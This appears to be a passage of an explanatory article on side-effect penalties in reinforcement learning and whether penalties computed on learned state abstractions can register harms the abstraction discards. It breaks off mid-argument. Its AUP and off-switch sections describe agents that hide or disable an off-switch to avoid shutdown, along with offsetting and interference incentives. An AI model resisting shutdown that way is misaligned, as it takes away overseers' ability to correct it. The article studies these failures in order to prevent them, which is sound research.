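# Can side-effect penalties see harms that an agent's learned state representation leaves out?

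## Side effects, impact penalties and state abstractions

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent causes in the world that its objective did not include. To discourage such changes, designers can subtract an impact penalty from the agent's reward, in proportion to how much an action changed things compared with some baseline. Both ideas belong mainly to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can.

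The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is faster. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, so even a tiny time saving is enough to make the robot prefer that path.

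*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The paper attributes such accidents to agents' actions affecting aspects of the environment that their models and objectives don't cover.

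### The decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to s′ under action a, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and the reward, so knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction.

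A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Following it from time t yields the return rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from s onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy after that. For an optimal policy the Q-values carry a star, and they satisfy

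Q∗(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ],

where E stands for the average over possible next states s′. An agent that knows Q∗ needs nothing else to act optimally. It picks the action with the largest Q∗ in whatever state it finds itself.

A made-up example shows why the robot breaks the vase. Suppose the state records the position of the robot and its box, and whether the vase is whole. Delivery earns 10 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The straight path takes four moves and breaks the vase on the second, while the detour takes six. The return is 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.29 for the straight path and 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90 for the detour, so an optimal robot goes straight.

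### A general penalty on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the usual form of the remedy. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

in place of the plain task reward. Here sₜ₊₁ is the state that the agent's action produced, and bₜ₊₁ is a baseline state, for instance the one that would have followed had the agent done nothing at this step. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between them, and the number β sets how much that difference costs. Suppose d equals 1 on the move that breaks the vase and 0 on every other move. With β = 2 the straight path now returns 7.29 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.49, less than the detour's 5.90, and the robot walks around.

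A penalty allows trade-offs that an outright ban would rule out. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but an agent cannot make an omelette without doing it, so a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however large the reward. In the example above, if a wall closed off the detour, the robot would still deliver the box and break the vase, since 5.49 is better than nothing. Whether that is the right outcome depends on the vase and on the value someone chooses for β.

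Designers could also add a penalty for breaking the vase to the reward. Amodei and colleagues grant that this works for a harm one has thought of, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and designers can't count on listing every such disruption in advance. Some harms are discovered only after release. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the makers of one robot vacuum learned only after deploying it in Asia that it could lock onto the hair of a person lying on the floor. Rewriting the reward at that stage can degrade the machine's main task or create new risks, so the machine has to be tested again. Krakovna and colleagues say that hand-written lists, penalties on predefined features of the state and trial-and-error repair of the reward can all be good enough in a narrow set of environments, but they take a lot of human input and are unlikely to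 scale to more varied environments.

A general approach is also promising because a solution to side effects found on one task might carry over to others. Amodei and colleagues observe that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing arrangement of a room or a city partly reflects what people wanted, and a random disturbance is more likely to spoil that than to improve it.

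So d has to respond to harms that its designers never named. The main proposals for d compare which states the agent can still reach, or how well it could still pursue other goals. Both take a state as input, and the formula above assumes that the state contains the vase.

### State abstractions and their fibers

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each full state to a description and may give different states the same description. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) uses the mathematical term fiber for the set of all states s that share a description z, so that φ(s) = z. If φ keeps the robot's position and drops the condition of the vase, each fiber holds two states with the robot at the same position, one with the vase whole and one with it in pieces. A policy that acts on φ(s) has to treat every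 state in a fiber alike. One abstraction is coarser than another if it merges everything the other merges and possibly more.

Merging states carelessly can leave an agent unable to predict the results of its actions. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a five-state example in which an abstraction merges states 2a and 2b, which the agent reaches from the start by different actions. The next move leads from 2a to state 3, but the same move leads from 2b to state 4. An agent that sees only the merged state can't predict where the move leads unless it remembers its previous action, so the Markov assumption fails. Theorists have therefore asked when two states can safely share a description, where "safely" means without loss to the task.

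Bisimulation is a strict criterion that allows φ to merge s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action, the two states give the same expected reward and lead into each fiber with the same total probability. In symbols, r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a), and the sum of P(s′ | s₁, a) over the states s′ in any one fiber equals the corresponding sum for s₂. Only the total for each fiber matters, not how the probability is distributed within it. The states with the whole vase and the broken vase meet both conditions because the reward is the same and each move takes the robot to the same next position. If the shards slowed the robot down, the two states would have different transitions, and the abstraction would have to keep them separate.

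Many papers, including the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), call the same standard model-irrelevance. This usage is slightly loose. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* shows that model-irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the reverse, so bisimulation can merge more states. The difference does not affect the vase example.

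Under a weaker standard, φ can merge s₁ and s₂ whenever their optimal Q-values match, meaning Q∗(s₁, a) = Q∗(s₂, a) for every action a. Suppose any action in s₁ gives 9 points at once and ends the episode, while any action in s₂ gives nothing now and 10 points one step later. With γ = 0.9, every action has an optimal Q-value of 9 in both states, so φ can merge them under this standard. Bisimulation separates them because their immediate rewards differ.

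In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman put these standards into one classification in *Towards a unified theory of state abstraction for MDPs*. Their short companion paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarizes it as five types of abstraction. In order, these preserve the one-step model, the Q-values of all policies, the optimal Q-values, the best action together with its value, and the best action alone. Planning with any of the first four yields a policy that is also optimal in the full MDP, but planning with the fifth can yield a suboptimal one.

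Their worked example bears on side effects, though it wasn't designed to. In a grid world, the state consists of two location variables and two others named Color and Counter, and the agent can raise Color or Counter from any square. The reward for raising Color depends on its current value, but the agent always loses one point for raising Counter, whatever Counter's value. The abstraction built on optimal Q-values keeps Color and the location and discards Counter, even though the agent can change Counter at any time. This is correct for the task, and the optimality guarantee holds, but the guarantee covers only the task reward and not any other reason someone might care about Counter.

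### Value equivalence

The third standard applies to models rather than states. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns approximate rewards and transitions and then plans with them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such a model need only give the right results in the calculations the planner will perform. The basic calculation is the Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update replaces v(s) with the expected value of r(s, A) + γv(S′), where π chooses the action A and the model supplies the next state S′. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give identical updates for every policy and function in those sets.

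How tightly this constrains the model depends on the sets of policies and functions. Adding a policy or function can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it, and with all policies and all functions only the true model is left. Grimm and colleagues prove that m suitably independent policies and k independent functions leave a family of transition models of dimension at most |S|(|S||A| − mk), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, an unconstrained transition model has 39,600 free dimensions. With four policies, ten functions lower the bound to 36,000, and it takes 100 functions, as many as there are states, to lower it to zero.

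Grimm and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage, and it is one for an agent with limited capacity. In their experiments on small control problems, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models fitted to predict transitions, most clearly when the model had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) restates the benefit, saying that the principle yields models that ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task.

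The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts a policy and a value. Training adjusts all three together so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match those produced by play and search. The only other objective is a routine term that keeps the network's weights small. The hidden state does not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules,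 and it set a record average score across 57 Atari games, so a hidden state can apparently leave out what does not affect the score without preventing a high score.

### Latents trained on reward and latents trained on observations

Outside textbook examples, φ is learned rather than written by hand. A neural network called an encoder turns camera frames or sensor readings into a latent, a vector of numbers that the agent treats as its state. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car whose cameras pick up the color of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees, neither of which helps it to steer. A latent that leaves these out and keeps the vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians lets the car learn from less data and cope better with an unfamiliar city. Too much information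 in the latent slows learning, but an agent whose latent leaves out too much can't learn the best policy. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as throwing away "as much information as possible" while keeping what decisions require.

A world model combines an encoder with a learned prediction of how the latent changes under the agent's actions, and the agent can plan by running the model forward. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that some world models predict future images or sensor readings, while others predict only latents, which takes less compute and is usually more useful for planning.

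Predicting latents is not enough by itself to train an encoder. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations* that an encoder with the same output for every input satisfies this objective perfectly, since its next latent never changes. Training needs something else to tie the latent to the environment, and that choice largely determines what information the latent keeps.

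Anchoring a state abstraction to task reward or task value makes it reward-shaped. MuZero is a clear example. Many later systems, including the TD-MPC family of control agents, train the latent state to predict its own next state as well as reward and value, which pushes it toward bisimulation. Good reward prediction does not prove that such a model has the dynamics right. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) compared released TD-MPC2 models of several sizes with their environments on a chosen set of observable quantities. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, had an error of 2.62 on those quantities, compared with 0.91 for the next-worst model, and its planning performance collapsed. Its reward-prediction error was the highest of the group but still small, at 0.091 compared with a low of 0.028.

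Reward-free training uses the observations themselves, or some other signal that does not depend on the task. If a decoder has to reconstruct the camera image exactly from the latent, and the vase is in view, the latent has to encode the vase's condition. Ni and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, a latent that supports prediction of both rewards and observations also meets the bisimulation-style standard, and that a latent that meets that standard also determines the optimal Q-values. Neither converse holds. Allen and colleagues instead train the encoder to identify which action led from one observation to the next and to distinguish real transitions between observations from fake ones.

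Working systems often mix the two. DreamerV2, a world-model agent for Atari games, learns from both image reconstruction and reward prediction. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that removing the image signal lowered performance on 51 games, raised it on 3 and left it level on 1. Removing the reward signal instead improved performance on a number of games, perhaps because a latent less tied to past rewards generalizes better. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) keeps task reward from updating the world model at all during exploration. When the agent later adapts to a task from a few examples, however, task data and reward do update the shared model, so its latent may not stay reward-free.

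Training without reward doesn't guarantee that the learned representation includes the vase either. Exact reconstruction is an ideal, and DreamerV3, a later version of the same agent, balances it against keeping latents predictable. The agent's camera may also never point at the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the general point that an agent's senses and its state representation together determine whether it can observe a side effect.

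Amodei and colleagues had seen part of the difficulty in 2016. They warned that a measure of change may be very sensitive to how the designer represents the state: under one representation a spinning fan is a constant feature of the room, and under another it is a room in constant change. With a learned encoder, training makes that choice, usually for the sake of the task. The agent's reward then becomes

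r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(φ(sₜ₊₁); φ(bₜ₊₁)),

with the deviation computed on descriptions and no longer on states. Can such a penalty still discourage a harm if φ comes from training on a reward to which that harm makes no difference?

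## How the main penalties are computed

The effect of a learned φ is easiest to judge by comparison with a penalty computed without one. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers defined the main penalties on the full state. These penalties differ mainly in their baseline and their deviation measure d.

### Three baselines

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. An agent then gets no penalty if it leaves the room as it found it. But it also gets penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid environment called Sushi to show this problem. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to get to a goal square, and it can take the dish off the belt on the way without any extra steps. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes the dish, and it is penalized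 for the loss. It can avoid this penalty by taking the dish away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that scenario too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But this baseline creates a different problem in the Vase environment, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks at the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Once it has collected the reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

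Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which resets at every step. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step, given everything it had already done, so doing nothing is never penalized. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it collects the reward. Every later baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

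On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a moving belt. One step later the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which a model of the environment runs forward from both the actual state and the baseline state with the agent doing nothing. The penalty then compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at one chosen future step, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them along the whole rollout, giving the difference k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. Rollouts can also penalize the agent for effects it planned to prevent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout the agent does nothing after takeoff, so the penalty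 reflects a fall even if the agent had planned its landing.

The inaction baselines also rest on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. That is usually true for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee spills in the baseline too. Lindner and colleagues regard finding a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control as an unsolved problem. Even so, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes side-effect methods as typically penalizing deviation from a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

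### Reachability and relative reachability

Given a baseline state b, the designer needs a number for how far the actual state s is from it. Krakovna and colleagues build theirs from reachability. For any two states x and y,

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. R is 1 when x and y are the same state and 0 when no policy ever leads from x to y. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state three certain steps away has a reachability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The agent can compute R one step at a time, because for different x and y

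R(x; y) = γᵣ · max over a of Σ P(z | x, a) R(z; y),

with the sum running over the possible next states z. Setting γᵣ = 1 gives undiscounted reachability, the highest probability of ever getting to y. If every action has a certain result, this is either 0 or 1.

The simplest deviation measure on this basis is unreachability, 1 − R(s; b), which depends on how hard it is to get from the actual state back to the baseline. Its weakness is that it ignores the magnitude of irreversible effects. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as there is no way back, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. If the task requires something irreversible, the penalty is therefore 1 whether the agent does it in the mildest way or the most destructive.

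Relative reachability (RR) looks at all the states the agent might want to get to, not only the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y and |S| is the number of states. For each y, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the actual state. Losses count in full and gains count as zero, and the penalty is the average.

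Krakovna and colleagues work through a room with two vases, which has four states. If both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks vase 1, it can reach only its current state and the state with both vases broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. Breaking both vases leaves it with one state and a penalty of 3/4, whereas unreachability would be 1 in both cases. They also consider a case in which the agent has broken only vase 1, but only vase 2 would have broken by default. The penalty is then 1/4, because the agent can't reach the state in which only vase 2 is broken. It can reach the state in which only vase 1 is broken, but this gain doesn't cancel the loss. A measure that only counted reachable states would show no change.

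The RR penalty rises with each additional harm, but by a smaller amount each time. In a room with a hundred independent vases, breaking the first removes half of the reachable states, breaking the second removes half of what remains, and so on. The penalty is 1/2 for breaking one vase and just under 1 for breaking all hundred, so an agent that has already broken ten vases incurs little extra penalty for breaking an eleventh. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about reaching some states much more than others.

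### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) puts goals in the place of states. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns the optimal Q-values Qᵢ∗ for each of them alongside its task. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

(1/n) · Σ |Qᵢ∗(s, a) − Qᵢ∗(s, no-op)|,

where the no-op is the action of doing nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline is thus built into the formula. This averaged form comes from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, who also took AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. The 2019 version instead divides the sum of the changes by the sum of the no-op Q-values, so that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten makes no difference to the penalty.

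None of the auxiliary rewards has to be about vases. In their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues generated each one by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for every state. They used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, and in one environment five were enough to prevent the side effect.

AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues give shutdown as the reason. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and doing nothing would let them. Hiding would preserve the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, so it would raise nearly all the Q-values compared with the no-op. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for hiding. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in an off-switch test that used the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any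 change left it alone. They add that penalizing any change can also keep an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

The same kind of example shows how much rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the off-switch. If it disables the switch at the first step, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because after a no-op it could still disable the switch at the second step. Comparing instead with a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing and is shut down gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

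AUP gives small penalties to actions that the agent can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from one state to another and back, with certainty and in at most k steps each way, then for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 the optimal values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a one-step change that can be undone in one step changes each optimal value by at most 1, while an irreversible change can change it by up to 10.

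### One formula for both

Krakovna and colleagues show that RR and AUP are versions of one formula,

d(s; b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s)),

which they call a value-difference measure. Here x ranges over whatever the designer treats as a source of value, Vₓ(s) is the value of state s according to x, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference into a charge. In RR, x ranges over the states, Vₓ is reachability, each weight is 1/|S|, and f keeps only losses. In AUP, x ranges over the auxiliary rewards, Vₓ is the optimal value, each weight is 1/n, and f is the absolute value. Designers can choose f separately from the rest, so there can be an RR that penalizes gains and an AUP that ignores them. With one auxiliary reward per state, which pays 1 on reaching that state and nothing otherwise, AUP's values become reachabilities, provided the agent can't collect the same reward twice.

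A difference between s and b adds to the penalty only if it changes at least one of the values Vₓ.

Recent methods still follow this pattern. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and averages only the decreases in Q-value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts an averaged AUP term to an agent that isn't sure which state it is in, by replacing each value with its expected value under the agent's beliefs. One of its example auxiliaries equals 1 in states where the off-switch works and 0 elsewhere.

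### A vase in a 3×3 grid

A made-up example is small enough to compare the two penalties by hand. On each turn, a robot on a 3×3 grid moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. A vase stands on the center square and breaks if the robot enters. There are 17 states, because the robot can be on any of 8 squares while the vase is whole and any of 9 once it is broken. The robot starts at middle-left and has to deliver its box to middle-right. It can go straight through the center in two moves, or around the edge in four, starting with a move up to the top-left corner.

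This example uses the undiscounted version of RR with the stepwise inaction baseline. If the robot stays at middle-left, it can still reach all 17 states, because it can break the vase later. If it enters the center, it can reach only the 9 states with a broken vase. It loses access to 8 of the 17 states, so the penalty is 8/17, or about 0.47. If it steps up instead, all 17 states remain reachable and the penalty is 0.

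For AUP, let γ be 0.9 and take two auxiliary rewards, each counted on the state that an action produces. "Vase intact" gives 1 for each step the vase is whole. The robot can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 after staying put or stepping up, but 0 after entering the center. "Be at the goal cell" gives 1 for each step the robot is at middle-right. After staying put, the robot needs two more moves to get there and can collect 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. From the center it needs one move and can collect 9, a change of 0.9 from staying put. From the top-left corner it needs three moves and can collect 7.29, a change of 0.81.

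| First move | Enter the center | Step up (detour) |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted RR | 8/17 ≈ 0.47 | 0 |
| AUP, change in "vase intact" | 10 | 0 |
| AUP, change in "be at the goal cell" | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| AUP, average of the two | 5.45 | 0.405 |

Both penalties are much larger for breaking the vase than for walking around it, but they treat harmless movement differently. Undiscounted RR does not penalize a step the robot can reverse. AUP penalizes every step of the detour, because each one changes how soon the robot could collect the goal-cell reward. Discounted RR would also add a small penalty, because after the step up the robot is one move away from its old position, which lowers the reachability of that state from 1 to 0.9.

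This affects which values of β work. As before, delivery earns 10 points. Without a penalty, the straight path returns 9 and the detour 7.29. Under RR, the robot takes the detour at any β above about 3.6. Under AUP, the discounted penalties add up to 5.9 for the straight path and about 1.5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour when β is between roughly 0.39 and 4.9 and stands still when β is higher. Designers often start with a high β and lower it until the agent begins to act. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering β in fixed steps can take it straight from a value that keeps the agent from acting to one that permits the side effect.

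The 8 lost states and the drop of 10 both depend on the state recording whether the vase is whole.

### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with unreachability, RR and the attainable-utility measure behind AUP. Besides Sushi and Vase, they used Box, an environment where the agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. Pushing the box down gives the shortest path but leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable.

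The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate number for each pair of state and action. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. The researchers scored behavior with a performance function that the agents never observed, scaled so that 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is the undesired one.

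| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails Box | Fails Sushi | Fails Sushi |
| Inaction | Fails Box, and also Vase if discounted | Passes all three if undiscounted and counting only losses; otherwise fails Vase | Fails Vase if counting any change; mixed result if counting only losses |
| Stepwise inaction | Fails Box | Passes all three | Passes all three |

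Unreachability fails on Box with every baseline because the agent can't restore the original arrangement after either push. If it pushes the box to the right, it can push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty of 1, and since the agent loses a point for each move, it takes the shorter path and wedges the box in the corner. RR penalizes wedging the box more than pushing it to the right, because once the box is in the corner the agent can't reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, while a push to the right makes fewer states unreachable. The attainable-utility measure also penalizes wedging more, because it changes the value of every auxiliary reward that depends on moving the box.

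Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the sushi test only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect how the agent treats the dish. In the inaction row, undiscounted RR gives no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because that is reversible, so the agent has nothing to offset. With a discount, RR gives a small penalty because the broken-vase state is a few steps further away than in the baseline, and this is enough to make the agent put the vase back.

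Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds in 2019. AUP, using rollouts from a perfect model, passed all five. They ran RR with the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and it failed the two gridworlds that tested for disabling an off-switch and for offsetting. They expect RR to pass these too with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for any change. So on small grids, the baseline and f seem to matter more than whether the penalty counts states or goals.

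The number of passes overstates the evidence that a penalty prevents harm. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so those two environments mostly test whether a penalty introduces bad behavior. Only Box, where the agent scored 0 without a penalty, tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden performance. A pass therefore means that some β works, but a designer who doesn't know the harms in advance wouldn't have the hidden performance score to help choose it.

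The computation also relied on assumptions that hold only in very small worlds. The program kept a table of R(x; y) for every pair of states encountered so far. At first, each state counted as reachable only from itself. After each move from s to s′, the program updated R(x; y) for every x from which the agent could reach s and every y it could reach from s′. This gives correct results only if all actions are deterministic. The program computed the baseline with a perfect simulator of what the no-op would have done.

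For the 3×3 grid, the table would have 17² = 289 entries. Adding ten yes-or-no facts to the state, such as whether each of ten lamps works, multiplies the number of states by 1,024 and the number of entries by about a million. Krakovna and colleagues accept that exact RR is not practical beyond gridworlds and suggest averaging over a set of representative states. AUP needs one Q-function for each auxiliary reward instead of a table of pairs, so Turner and colleagues expected it to scale better. But the random rewards of 2019 assigned a number to every state, which is possible only if the states can be listed.

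In a large world, an agent will hardly ever return to exactly the same state, so Krakovna and colleagues define a variant of reachability that gives the agent credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a state at distance δ from the target. A state close to the target therefore gets almost full credit. The penalty then depends on which differences between states the designer's distance measure counts. Lindner and colleagues raise a related concern that advanced agents may benefit from changing their own features to predict better, in which case designers would have no control over how fine-grained the features are.

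### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, went back to the question of why side effects matter. Their answer is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. A broken vase is a loss because a later task might be to put flowers in it. So they add a reward for staying able to do such tasks:

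r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) Vᵢ∗(s).

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. Vᵢ∗(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps to the target, so it is discounted reachability again.

In this basic form, the reward encourages interference. An agent that takes the sushi off the belt keeps every future task involving sushi possible, so it earns more reward. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. Both agents attempt task i, and the real one earns the reward only once both have reached the target. If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a sushi task, so the real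 agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

In a deterministic environment, the future-task reward for each target y is the smaller of R(s; y) and R(b; y), where b is the reference agent's state. The loss in RR is R(b; y) minus that smaller value. Since the agent cannot affect R(b; y), rewarding the smaller value and penalizing the loss create the same incentives. The future-task reward is therefore in effect RR with the inaction baseline, but derived from an account of why side effects are bad.

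The derivation also includes a formal definition of interference. An auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than the baseline policy does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their reward with a baseline never creates this incentive when each action has only one possible result. When chance is involved, the comparison has to be with what would have happened on that particular occasion. For example, if a person has a 10% probability of walking in and breaking the vase, the agent shouldn't stop the person when that happens, and shouldn't break the vase itself when it doesn't. Nobody knows how to compute what would have happened outside a simulator.

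In the same paper they turned against the stepwise baseline, with the example of an agent that has to go to the store. The agent opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a rollout, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. One step later, however, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away and has no reason to close the door. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase stays whole in the baseline, so the agent does have a reason to close the door. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that she no longer considers the stepwise baseline a good idea, but that inaction from the start isn't satisfying either, because a world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been working. She suggested that the task reward could prevent bad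 offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for every state in which the rescued vase is whole.

The 2020 experiments compared an exact version of the future-task reward, which stores values in tables, with a learned version. The learned version uses a universal value function approximator (UVFA), a neural network that takes a current state and a target state and estimates how easily the agent can get from one to the other. Besides Sushi, Box and a simpler vase environment, the tests included two puzzles called Soko-coin, with two or three coins to collect and as many boxes in the way. The agent can save time by pushing boxes to places it can't move them back from. The coins disappear when the agent takes them, so some irreversible change is unavoidable. For comparison, the researchers also ran an agent with no auxiliary reward and one with a reward for being able to return to the starting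 state. The table gives the average number of interference events per episode for Sushi and of side effects for the other environments.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
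| Future tasks, no baseline, learned | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, learned | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

With a baseline, the exact version avoided every side effect and all interference wherever it could run. The reward for being able to return to the start worked only on Vase, where the agent can finish without doing anything irreversible. The learned version removed most of the harm, but about one episode in eight still ended with a broken vase. Only the learned version could handle the largest puzzle, and about a third of the side effects remained there.

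The gap between the two versions does not isolate the effect of approximation, because their setups differed in other ways. On the two-box puzzle, the exact agents trained for a million episodes with a discount factor of 0.99, and the learned agents trained for 100,000 with a discount factor of 0.95. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β so that the exact agents still earned the full task reward, but required the learned agents to earn only 90% of it.

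The learned version uses a compressed representation. One part of the network encodes the current state as five numbers, another does the same for the target, and the network combines the two sets to produce its estimate. But the network received full states as input, and its training signal was how easily the agent could reach other states, including states that differed only in a box's position. The task reward did not affect what information the five numbers retained.

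## The view that a penalty cannot see what the abstraction has merged

The network in the future-task experiments received full states as input, and its training signal depended on the boxes. An agent that plans with a latent representation learned for its task has neither advantage. If training has given the intact vase and the broken vase the same representation, a penalty computed from that representation is the same for both.

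### Equal descriptions, equal penalties

The argument needs one line of algebra. Let s₁ and s₂ be two states in the same fiber, so that φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). A penalty that takes only descriptions as input then gives

d(φ(s₁); φ(b)) = d(φ(s₂); φ(b))

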